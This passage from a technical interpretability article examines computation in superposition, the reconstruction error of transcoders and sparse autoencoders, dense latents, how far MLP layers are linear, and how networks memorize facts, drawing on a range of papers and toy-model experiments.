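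At this size, the omitted factors include $(\log 1{,}000)^8$, which is about 5 million, or ten times the number of pairs. The theorems therefore show how slowly the number of neurons needed grows with $m$, but not how many neurons 1,000 features would need.

### Upper and lower bounds

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how many neurons a network needs to compute a chosen list of $m'$ ANDs when its inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition. Up to constant factors, they find that the answer lies between

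$$\sqrt{m'\log m'}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$$

The lower bound on the number of neurons, $n$, comes from a counting argument. The network's weights must encode which ANDs it computes and in what order, which takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, an $n \times n$ weight matrix holds on the order of $n^2$ bits, so $n$ must be at least about $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$. The bound holds for any activation function, even if the network makes some errors.

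The upper-bound construction assigns each AND its own random set of neurons and routes both of its inputs there. A bias of −1 removes the signal if only one input is active, and averaging and thresholding then remove the noise from overlapping sets. Features that appear in many ANDs need separate treatment because they would cause too much overlap.

For all 499,500 pairs, and ignoring constants, the two formulas give about 2,600 and 9,300 neurons. Both are far above the 100 from $m^{2/3}$, partly because the two papers count different things. Hänni and colleagues allow a separate readout vector for every AND and don't count the numbers in those vectors. Adler and Shavit require the network to pack its outputs back into a narrow layer, as an MLP in a transformer must. They acknowledge that an earlier version of the Hänni construction, which left inputs and outputs uncompressed, beats their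 lower bound.

The upper bound assumes only two features are active at once. For $v$ active features, it grows by a factor on the order of $v\,2^v\log m$. With 30 active features, $2^v$ alone is about a billion, so neither construction comes close to handling that case efficiently, though a better one might.

The lower bound also means that a layer of $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ ANDs. For 10,240 neurons this is about 11 million, again ignoring the constant factor, compared with 262,000 latents in the widest open transcoders. In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research extended the idea from gates to small networks packed inside a larger one. They too found that how much fits depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons.

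### What a transcoder pays

For the layer with 1,000 features, a transcoder could list every pair of features, list only the pairs that later layers use, or copy the layer's shared neurons. The table is for clean binary inputs with 30 active features, and its second row is for the case where later layers use 10,000 pairs chosen at random.

| Transcoder | Latents | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
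| One latent for every pair | 499,500 | 435 |
| One latent for each of 10,000 useful pairs | 10,000 | 9 |
| Copy of the random-subset layer above | 10,240 | about 2,300 |

The complete list of ANDs is about twice as wide as the widest open transcoders and has three times as many active latents as the densest ones. Its width grows with the square of the number of features, so 10,000 features would need 50 million latents. The number of active latents (L0) depends only on how many features are active. A limit of 150 active latents is enough for the 136 pairs among 17 active features, but with 30 active features, at least 285 of the 435 true ANDs would be dropped. If every AND wrote a random vector of the same length, dropping that many would lose about two-thirds of the output's variance. A linear skip connection wouldn't help much, because only about 6 percent of the variance in such a layer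 is linear in the features.

Sparse linear maps, again with one transform per feature, would need only 30 active units. But each transform could need a rank of up to 999, and together the transforms would have about twice as many parameters as the complete list.

The second row of the table is much more encouraging, because a transcoder of ordinary size can list all the ANDs that later layers use if there are only 10,000 of them. L0 would probably be higher than 9 in practice, since training favors pairs that often occur together, but it would have to rise a lot to reach 150.

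There is good reason to expect many unused ANDs, because Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights also makes the AND of every pair of features readable. To read a pair's AND, one adds the outputs of the neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those where the signs differ. This works because two features that push a neuron in the same direction change its input more than two that partly cancel, and the ReLU turns this into a difference in average output. Nobody designed or trained such a layer to compute these ANDs, so finding one with a probe in a language model doesn't show that the model uses it.

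Unused ANDs can still raise a transcoder's FVU if they change the MLP's output. Computation in superposition might therefore explain much of the reconstruction error that barely affects KL divergence.

### What small networks learn

In 2026, two researchers hand-built a six-neuron network that recognizes eight famous athletes from their first and last names. Each neuron covers four athletes and fires when the input combines any of their first names with any of their last names. Each athlete's full name activates three neurons, and the network accepts a name only if three fire. It therefore accepts "Peyton Manning" but rejects "Peyton Ruth", which activates only two. Twelve neurons would be enough for 64 athletes.

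They then trained a network of the same size on the task. A couple of its neurons voted as in the handmade design, but others worked in pairs and used a different strategy. They gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score:

| Name | Score | Name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe | 1 | Ruth | −1 |
| Peyton | 2 | Manning | −2 |

The first-name and last-name scores add up to 0 for a correct name, but to 1 for "Peyton Ruth". One neuron in the pair fires when the total is positive and the other when it is negative, and either one firing counts against the name. Two such neurons can recognize any number of people, as long as no two people share a first or last name.

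This second strategy doesn't compute a separate AND for each athlete, and it gives later layers no information about which athlete the name belongs to. A transcoder could copy it exactly with two latents, neither of which would stand for a particular person. We therefore can't infer how many ANDs a layer computes from the size of the list it has memorized. The researchers suspect, though, that a network that has to recall facts about each person would need the voting method.

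A more widely used toy model turned out to be misleading. The network with which Braun and colleagues tested weight decomposition seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and its error was lower than if it had computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to the network's residual connection. The connection passed the inputs through random directions that were not quite perpendicular, so each output also received a little of every other input. In effect, the MLP was learning

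$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+Mx$$

where the matrix $M$ mixes the inputs. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network that had already learned with the mixing term also went straight back to the ordinary error when they continued training without it. The 50 neurons had mostly been using the 50 strongest directions of $M$.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. With squared error, the network still learned half the functions and ignored the others, but with the fourth power it learned all 100 about equally well. Its loss was then about 1/28 that of a network that ignores half of them.

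The choice of loss function matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Ten errors of 0.3 add up to 0.9 under squared error, nearly as much as one error of 1, but to only 0.081 under fourth-power error.

The solution closely resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Each feature activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons made the network output the second feature every time. The network also scales its outputs to about 81 percent of the correct value, which limits leakage into absent features.

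*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that the contrast between the two losses held across 400 small networks. With the fourth-power loss, about four to ten features could be active, depending on the network's width, before some feature became impossible to recover linearly. With squared error, the limit stayed at one. It's hard to say which result carries over to language models, because they train on prediction loss and nobody knows which kind of error that favors inside a single MLP layer.

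The networks in both of these studies computed a function of each feature separately. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute ANDs of pairs of features, using 100 binary features with three active at a time. These features form 4,950 pairs, and the main network had 1,000 neurons. It solved the task with a dense circuit in which every neuron contributes to every AND.

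In this circuit, each neuron gives every feature one of two weights, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of features, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. The table shows their activations with a bias of 0.05 and no other feature active.

| Weights for the two features | Neither active | First active | Second active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
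| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces the noise from other features. Newgas estimates that with $s$ active features and $d$ neurons, the variance of the error grows as $s^2/d$, so going from three active features to 30 would multiply the variance by 100.

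The network kept this dense circuit even when it had enough neurons to give each pair its own. Newgas attributes this to two things: spreading each computation across many neurons reduces noise, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also favors the dense circuit. With ten or more active features, though, training began to produce degenerate solutions, especially in narrow networks. Some of these just added the two features and multiplied the sum by 0.4.

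The training setup probably favored making every AND readable. Newgas weighted the loss so that the rare pairs with both features present counted as much in total as the far more common pairs with one or none, and the readout had separate weights for every pair. Training a language model creates no comparable pressure to make all 4,950 ANDs readable.

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports a related code in a network trained to spread probability evenly over a small set of given tokens. The network assigned each token a nearly binary pattern of neurons, and it occasionally included a wrong token when the given tokens' patterns together covered that token's pattern. Gibson notes that there is no evidence that language models do this.

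### Indirect evidence from language models

Computing in superposition creates noise, so a deep network that computes this way should remove small errors while preserving real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this error correction in six language models. They moved an early activation towards a direction that probably represents a feature, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They measured how far they could move it before activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount, and repeated this with mixtures of two such directions.

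If a model responds only to the overall size of a change, the limits for all the mixtures form an ellipse once each direction is rescaled by its own sensitivity, and the ellipse's equation has an exponent of 2. If the model suppresses mixtures more than pure features, the exponent is higher. In Gemma 2 9B, the median exponent was 2.3 for the probable feature directions and close to 2 for random ones. The other five models also gave values above 2. With an exponent of 2.3, the limit for an equal mixture is about 5 percent further out than it would be on an ellipse.

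The effect was small but consistent across models and settings. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated away from them, so the low values in language models could come from imperfect guesses about the features. But the researchers point out that the models might instead have learned to be robust, or might push unusual activations back towards familiar ones without treating features as fixed directions. The test also covers nearly the whole stack of layers, so it can't show how many ANDs any one MLP computes.

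There is also evidence against this. Hänni and colleagues expect a network that makes heavy use of superposition to have few features confined to one or a few neurons. Yet neuron features account for more than half of all activations in many open transcoders. Gated MLPs don't seem to spread everything as widely as these constructions do, at least for strong activations in later layers. There could still be many shared ANDs among the weak activations.

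### A test on a real MLP

The most direct test would measure how pairs of features interact in an existing layer. Take a natural input $x$ that contains features $j$ and $k$, and let $v_j$ and $v_k$ be their contributions to it. Their interaction is

$$I_{jk}=\text{MLP}(x)-\text{MLP}(x-v_j)-\text{MLP}(x-v_k)+\text{MLP}(x-v_j-v_k)$$

$I_{jk}$ is zero if the layer handles the two features separately. If the layer computes their AND, $I_{jk}$ is the vector that the AND adds to the output. In a gated MLP, $I_{jk}$ will be nonzero for almost every pair, because the neurons multiply their readings. Researchers would therefore also need to subtract $I_{jk}$ from the layer's output and check whether this changes the model's predictions more than subtracting a random vector of the same length does.

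A sample of 10,000 pairs from 1,000 features would give a fairly good estimate of the share of interactions that matter. If 1 percent of them mattered, the layer would have about 5,000 useful ANDs, which a transcoder could easily list. If half of them mattered, there would be about 250,000 from these 1,000 features alone, and a full-sized model has many more features. Interactions that are negligible one at a time might matter together, so the experiment should also remove all the interactions on a token at once.

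Computing $I_{jk}$ for a trained transcoder on the same inputs would show which of the useful ANDs it misses. Repeating the measurement on an MLP with random weights would show how much interaction arises without training. The weak point is the choice of $v_j$ and $v_k$, which would have to come from contrasting prompts or a sparse autoencoder. If those directions mix several of the model's features, the count of useful ANDs could be much too high or much too low.

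## Is the leftover error unlearned features or dense computation?

A transcoder's error could come mostly from rare features it has no latents for, such as one for a phrase that appears once in ten million tokens. Or the MLP might make hundreds of small contributions to its output on every token, too many for a sparse layer to represent. More width would fix the first problem but not the second. The evidence on transcoders is less direct than on SAEs, where the most careful study of the question found signs of both problems, along with errors that the SAE itself introduces.

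### How small contributions add up

Suppose that on each token an MLP's output is the sum of 10 strong contributions of length 1 and 1,000 weak ones of length 0.1, all in perpendicular directions and with random signs. The strong contributions have a total variance of $10\times1^2=10$ and the weak ones have $1{,}000\times0.1^2=10$, so the weak ones account for half of the variance.

Now take a transcoder that has a perfect latent for every contribution and sign, and let it use the strongest ones first.

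| Active latents | FVU |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 48% |
| 150 | 43% |
| 810 | 10% |

A wider transcoder would not change these numbers, because this one already has every latent it could use. A sparsity penalty has the same effect as a fixed limit. Each weak contribution lowers the squared error by only 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 per active latent would switch off all 1,000 weak contributions and keep the 10 strong ones.

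Suppose instead that the output has 20 strong contributions per token, each from a rare feature, and the transcoder has no latents for half of them. FVU is again 50 percent, but adding the missing latents would bring it to zero with only 20 active per token.

Dense computation isn't always hard to replace, though. If the 1,000 weak contributions add up to a linear function of the input, a linear skip connection can reproduce their sum without any latents.

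### The floor in the scaling law

The SAE scaling law in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) has a floor, which is the part of the error that extra width does not remove. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and were at first unsure why there should be a floor.

In their fitted formula, this floor is about 19 percent of the variance for 64 active latents. The part of the error that shrinks with width is about 13 percent of the variance for a million latents and 7 percent for 16 million, so at the larger size the floor would make up more than two-thirds of the error.

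The floor describes the error at widths that people can train. It cannot be the limit as width goes to infinity because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE could work as a lookup table.

They suggested that the activations might contain some unstructured noise. Increasing the width would remove very little of it. If the noise has equal variance in 2,560 directions, the best match among a million random latents captures about 0.9 percent of that variance, and the best among a billion captures about 1.4 percent. The error from this noise would therefore look constant over any practical range of widths.

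The floor also falls by only about 6 percent each time the number of active latents doubles. In the example with 1,000 weak contributions, going from 50 to 100 active latents lowers FVU by about 5 percent. The fit is therefore consistent with leftover error made of many small contributions, though other causes could produce an equally slow decline.

### Splitting an SAE's error into parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They used SAEs trained on the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE they fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation $x$:

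$$x-\text{SAE}(x)\approx B\,x$$

They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error.

A missing feature should show up in the part of the error that is linear in $x$. Suppose $x$ contains a feature with strength $w$ along a unit vector $v$, and the SAE has no latent for it. The error then contains $w\,v$. If $v$ is perpendicular to the other features, $w\,v=v\,(v\cdot x)$, which is a linear function of $x$. The SAE can also give an existing latent the wrong strength, perhaps because another feature pushed it over its threshold. These errors depend on which latents are active, so a single matrix can't predict them well.

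Engels and colleagues fitted the matrices on 150,000 tokens and tested them on another 97,000. The predicted error explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the actual error, depending on the SAE. Its cosine similarity with $x$ was only about 0.5, so it was not just correcting for reconstructions that were too short. If it were, it would point in the same direction as $x$.

The linear share of the error was smaller in wider SAEs. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as width grew at a fixed L0. To use invented numbers, if FVU fell from 20 to 16 percent and the nonlinear part stayed at 10, the linear part would fall from 10 to 6. In earlier and later layers, the nonlinear error seemed to decline somewhat with width, but there were few SAEs to compare. The nonlinear error also fell when more latents were active.

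Engels and colleagues then extrapolated to larger SAEs. They assumed that the nonlinear error would remain constant, and they fitted a power law with a floor to the total error. The floor of the total was higher than the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain at any width. This gives three parts:

- absent features, the linear error that more width would remove;
- linear error that remains however wide the SAE becomes;
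- nonlinear error.

Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense component. If the dense component lies mostly in directions that the learned features don't use, the matrix $B$ can recover it, so it belongs to the linear error that remains. On this account, the nonlinear error, which width doesn't remove, consists mainly of mistakes the SAE makes with the features it has learned rather than dense computation.

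They tested this account on artificial activations made from an SAE's reconstructions, so the true features were known. They added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component and to the SAE's output to imitate its mistakes. The estimated dense part correlated with the first noise at 0.98, and the estimated mistakes correlated with the second at 0.90. When they built the activations from random directions instead, the method failed even without noise. The labels therefore depend on real activations resembling sums of SAE latents, and whether they do is part of the question.

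### Whether the two kinds of error really differ

If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are either off or on at a fixed strength $s_i$, its squared length is a linear function of the vector itself:

$$\|v\|^2=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}s_i^2=\Big(\sum_i s_i\,v_i\Big)\cdot v$$

Engels and colleagues tested for sparse features by measuring how well a linear function of the activation predicts the squared length of each error. The prediction was notably better for the linear error than for the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

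A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error from one layer of Gemma 2 9B left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear error. Its latents also scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are consistent but small. If the split between linear and nonlinear error cleanly separated missing features from mistakes, the differences should have been much larger.

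Putting each part of the error back into the model reduced prediction loss roughly in proportion to that part's size, so leaving out the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse.

Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents, keeping the dictionary and L0 the same. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error stayed almost constant. If that error consists of mistakes, most of them must come from the dictionary, not the encoder.

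Curvature may also explain the leftover error. *The Geometric Wall* trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature were varied independently. Dimension mainly determined how fast error fell as the SAE got wider, and curvature mainly determined the error at the largest width. SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

A few active latents can only produce a flat patch, which leaves a small gap wherever the surface bends. For a patch of width $h$, the gap is proportional to $h^2$, so the squared error is proportional to $h^4$. Halving $h$ cuts the squared error by a factor of 16, but covering a ten-dimensional surface then takes $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times as many patches. The error keeps falling as latents are added, but so slowly that it could easily look like a floor over the numbers of latents researchers can train. This error would come from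 the surface's curvature, not from rare features or dense computation.

### What carries over to transcoders

All of this concerns SAEs. A transcoder's target is not its input, so the regression on $x$ means something different. If a transcoder lacks a latent for the AND of two features, its error contains that AND, which is far from linear in the input. For two independent features, each present on 5 percent of tokens, the best linear function explains less than 10 percent of the variance of their AND. The method would therefore count most of the error from this missing latent as nonlinear.

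Regressing the error on the MLP's true output would solve this problem. The output contains whatever the missing latent should have added, just as an SAE's input contains the features the SAE misses. But the nonlinear part of the error would still be harder to interpret than with an SAE, because it would combine errors from poor training with errors from the transcoder having to approximate products with a single nonlinearity. No one seems to have published this analysis for transcoders.

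In the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78 percent of the MLP's neurons had at least one matching latent at a width of 32,000, and 93 percent did at 256,000. Increasing the width to a million did not raise that share. Past 256,000 latents, the error can't be due mainly to neurons without a matching latent, though it could still come from rare combinations of neurons or from weak activity. They report that in informal checks, weak activations seemed at least as interpretable as strong ones. If that holds up, dense computation might still be interpretable.

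A transcoder can also have errors when there is neither dense computation nor a shortage of latents, as the one in *Sparse Transformer* did.

### How much influence error nodes carry

Attribution graphs show how much transcoder errors matter on a particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge in the graph and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

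$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Researchers usually summarize this matrix with two scores. The completeness score is the share of incoming edges that come from interpretable nodes, weighted by how much each receiving node influences the output. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines the replacement score as the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that flows through interpretable latents.

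The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If the output gets 70 percent of its input from a latent and the latent gets 60 percent of its input from tokens, only 42 percent of the influence traces back to the prompt.

On the example prompt for which Ameisen and colleagues traced 61 percent of the influence with a cross-layer transcoder and 37 percent with ordinary ones, the completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78. The cross-layer version seems to have done better mainly because its paths are shorter. On a different prompt, they averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. If 20 and 22 percent of the influence is lost at each step, the shares that survive paths of these lengths are

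$$0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60,\qquad 0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$$

This calculation is rough because it combines scores from one prompt with path lengths from another, but it suggests that letting latents write to later layers removed relatively little of the error at each step. Doing so may also not be worthwhile if the model really takes the steps that the shorter paths leave out.

The scores can overstate the importance of errors because they use absolute values, which count two contributions in full even if they cancel. They also don't show what the error nodes contain. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) includes the total and average influence of error nodes among the inputs to a classifier for faulty reasoning steps. These measures could help detect faulty reasoning even if nobody can interpret the errors.

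Error nodes are constants in these graphs, but the real error can change when someone intervenes on the model. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) measured the consequences in graphs built from SAEs. When the later SAE latents were set to their correct post-intervention activations but the old reconstruction error was kept, the predicted effect on the model's output scores was still off by 0.269 on average. With the updated error, the prediction was almost exact. The error therefore carried part of the intervention's effect and was not just fixed background noise. A transcoder's error might respond in the same way, and an attribution graph would then miss whatever passes through it.

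### Latents that fire on many tokens

SAEs do find some dense structure, which they represent with latents active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that many of these latents are real features. Researchers had suspected that training produces them by accident, and some had added penalties to remove them.

In their main experiment, they removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from one layer's activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. If training always produced some dense latents, the new SAE should have learned them in other directions.

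Most of the densest latents came in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can take either sign.

Sun and colleagues identified what some of these latents do in Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text, which is useful on every token. Others, in the last layers, promote words that begin with a particular letter. A few lie along directions that barely affect which word the model predicts but control how confident it is. Removing one pair of these made the model more confident.

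In the middle layers, some pairs seem to track the current topic, with a different meaning in each text. In one text a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Strengthening one side of a pair often shifted the model's continuation towards the matching topic. A description of such a latent based on examples from many texts would probably make little sense.

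Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features. Even finding a real dense subspace doesn't show which directions within it the model uses, because an SAE can reconstruct the same subspace with many different sets of latents.

Dense latents also use up much of a small L0. In the last layer studied, 21 latents for initial letters made up 20 percent of the dense latents, so there were about 105 dense latents in total. Since each is active on more than a tenth of tokens, together they add more than 10 to the average L0. An SAE or transcoder with 50 active latents per token has little room for more dense signals, and it will drop the weak ones first. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel next to the sparse latents, which would leave more of the 50 for sparse features.

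### How much of an MLP is linear

The simplest kind of dense computation is a linear map, in which every input direction can affect every output on every token. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested how well such a map can replace an MLP by fitting one to each tested MLP on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, substituting it for that MLP, and measuring the increase in the model's perplexity. Balogh tested every layer of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, all but the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, and a handful of layers in each of the smaller Pythia models.

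| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 raised perplexity by less than 4 percent. Replacing a layer near either end raised it more, and replacing the first layer broke the model. Part of the increase may come from the fit, because 10,000 tokens are not many for a map with 2,560 inputs.

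Using the linear map increases the loss very unevenly across tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, it raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token but by at least 0.45 on the worst 5 percent. The need for a nonlinearity evidently depends on context, because the words themselves did not predict which tokens would be worst. Balogh listed the words for which the linear map did badly on one set of Wikipedia articles, and the loss increases for those words on other articles had a correlation of only 0.04 with the original increases.

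This pattern would support using transcoders with a skip connection, since a linear map plus sparse latents suits an MLP whose dense part is mostly linear and whose nonlinear part matters on few tokens. But a small rise in perplexity when one layer is replaced can also mean that the model doesn't depend much on that layer. When Balogh replaced 12 middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once, perplexity rose by 246 percent. Replacing any one of them alone raised it by at most about 2.5 percent, and 12 such increases would compound to only about 34 percent. So either small errors in one layer make errors in the others much more harmful, or the layers can partly compensate for one another.

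Balogh also argues that some of the nonlinear MLPs were "actively harmful", because a version of GPT-2 Medium with four layers partly linearized had 17.3 percent lower perplexity after fine-tuning. Most of that gain came from the fine-tuning, because the original model improved by 14.8 percent with the same training. A version with four fully linear layers improved by 13.5 percent. None of the six models has gated MLPs, so it remains unclear how well a linear map would do in Gemma, Llama or Qwen.

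### An experiment to tell them apart

The best way to separate rare features from dense computation would be to make the rare features common in the training data without changing the MLP. One could train two transcoders on the same layer, one on general text and the other only on text from a narrow field, such as organic chemistry. Both would have the same width, L0 and number of training tokens, and a skip connection so that linear computation doesn't add to the error. Both would then be tested on new chemistry text.

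Features that are rare in general text would be common in the specialist's training data, so it should learn latents for them, while dense computation would be equally dense for both transcoders. If the general transcoder has an FVU of 20 percent on the chemistry text and the specialist has 8 percent, much of the error came from features that the general one had not learned. If the specialist has 19 percent, rare features are a poor explanation. Raising the specialist's L0 would then test whether the remaining error consists of many small contributions. If it does, the error should keep falling gradually as more latents become active.

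The weakness of this test is that a narrow field also has less variety, so dense computation might vary along fewer directions there. The specialist could then do better even if the leftover error came from dense computation. The Sparse Transformer testbed could serve as a control because its layer has no dense computation. Researchers could run the comparison on it twice, once unchanged and once with a dense component of known size added to the layer's output, and check whether the method recovers that size.

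Putting each part of the error back into the model separately, as Engels and colleagues did with SAEs, could also show how much a dense remainder affects the model's predictions.

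## Are memorized lookup tables sparse in any useful sense?

An MLP layer may store a huge number of unrelated facts, such as which sport each athlete plays. A transcoder with one latent per fact would have a very low L0, because only one or two facts matter on any given token, but it would need as many latents as there are facts. The MLP uses far fewer neurons because each neuron helps store many facts, and researchers have found it very hard to describe this sharing more simply than by listing the facts.

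### Pure memorization

A team at Google DeepMind calls a task pure memorization if the known examples don't help predict the answers to new ones, except by showing how common each answer is. For example, the basketball player LeBron James's team gives no clue to Donovan Mitchell's.

In a pure memorization task, no property shared by many names helps predict the answer, because such a property would allow generalization. We therefore can't interpret the steps between a name and its answer as useful general concepts.

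Most real facts combine general patterns with details that must be memorized. English plurals usually add "s", but a learner still has to memorize exceptions such as "children". Similarly, the cultural origin of an athlete's name may weakly predict their sport. In such cases, we might hope that a few general latents represent the rule and separate latents represent the exceptions.

### The athlete study of 2023

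The definition came from a DeepMind team's attempt to explain how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. The team gave the model prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where the answer was baseball, basketball or American football. They chose athletes because a first name or surname alone rarely identifies the sport, so the model has to combine the two.

For two-token names, the first two attention layers add the first name's embedding to the surname's position. Five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total then perform the lookup on this sum, after which a linear readout can recover the sport. Attention heads in later layers carry the answer to the end of the prompt.

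But the researchers could not break the five MLP layers down into simpler steps. The neurons that contributed most directly to the answer already responded to full names before their own nonlinearity, so earlier neurons must have done some of the work of combining the parts of each name. This contradicts the researchers' first hypothesis, that each neuron recognizes full names by itself, with different neurons firing for different groups of athletes.

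Their other main idea was that the first few MLP layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, and the later ones look up the sport for that code. An arbitrary code would contain no information about the sport, but the linear readout improved steadily through those early layers. The team suspected that a weaker version was partly true but found it very hard to test.

The researchers stopped after six or seven person-months and recommended treating these layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector containing facts about the person. They acknowledged that many explanations could fit their data, because they had only 1,500 facts to explain 50,000 neurons. One of them later concluded, partly from this experience, that the field should try other approaches, such as transcoders.

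### Four facts that one neuron cannot separate

In 2026, two interpretability researchers studied the problem in a network small enough to analyze completely. The network receives two tokens and returns a label. The pairs and their labels are random, so it can only memorize them. Adding an MLP layer let the network learn 60 to 373 percent more facts, a larger effect than any other component had. Attention was unnecessary, since adding the two tokens' embeddings worked at least as well.

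In the simplest version, each neuron computes

$$\text{ReLU}\big(p(x,y)\big),\qquad p(x,y)=f(x)+g(y)$$

where $f(x)$ is its weight for the first token and $g(y)$ is its weight for the second. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the neurons, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

Suppose the pairs $ab$ and $cd$ have a certain label, while $ad$ and $cb$ have other labels. Both combinations use the same four tokens, so

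$$p(a,b)+p(c,d)=p(a,d)+p(c,b)$$

Suppose the label's score depends on a single neuron, and the label applies when $p$ exceeds some threshold $T$. As with the latent for "the sum is 5", if $ab$ and $cd$ both exceed $T$, so does at least one of $ad$ and $cb$, which then wrongly gets the label. The same holds if the label applies when $p$ is below $T$. Other labels could still outscore this one on $ad$ and $cb$, but then other neurons would be distinguishing the pairs.

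The pattern is very common in random data. If there are 100 possible tokens in each position and every pair gets one of 100 labels at random, we should expect about 4,800 such patterns per label.

Two neurons can separate the four facts. Let neuron 1 have weights 1 for $a$, −1 for $b$, −1 for $c$ and 1 for $d$, and let neuron 2 have the opposite weights.

| Pair | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Label's score (minus the sum) |
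|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $cd$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $ad$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| $cb$ | 0 | 2 | −2 |

### How hand-written weights compare with trained ones

The researchers challenged others to write weights for this network without gradient descent and match the number of facts that training can store. They reasoned that anyone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to build one that stores them.

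Their own solution extends the table to many labels. Each label gets a set of neurons that partly overlaps other labels' sets. The weights keep all of a label's neurons at zero on that label's facts and activate as many of them as possible on other facts. The correct label then scores exactly zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is active.

The number of facts that trained networks could store was roughly proportional to their number of weights, and both grew roughly with the square of the network's width. When the hand-written networks had to get only 90 percent of the facts right, the number they could store grew at nearly the same rate, but it was 9.7 times smaller than for trained networks. Training the output weights while keeping the hand-written input weights reduced this factor to about 3.5. When every fact had to be right, the fully hand-written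 networks fell further behind as the networks grew, and at one size they stored about 27 times fewer facts.

One of the researchers soon reported that AI agents had found hand-written weights that store about as many facts as trained weights. That doesn't yet explain the trained networks, which could store their facts differently. For example, the original hand-written solution represents a label by the set of neurons that are inactive, while trained networks seem to use patterns of active neurons. The agents' next task was to find weights that also look like trained ones.

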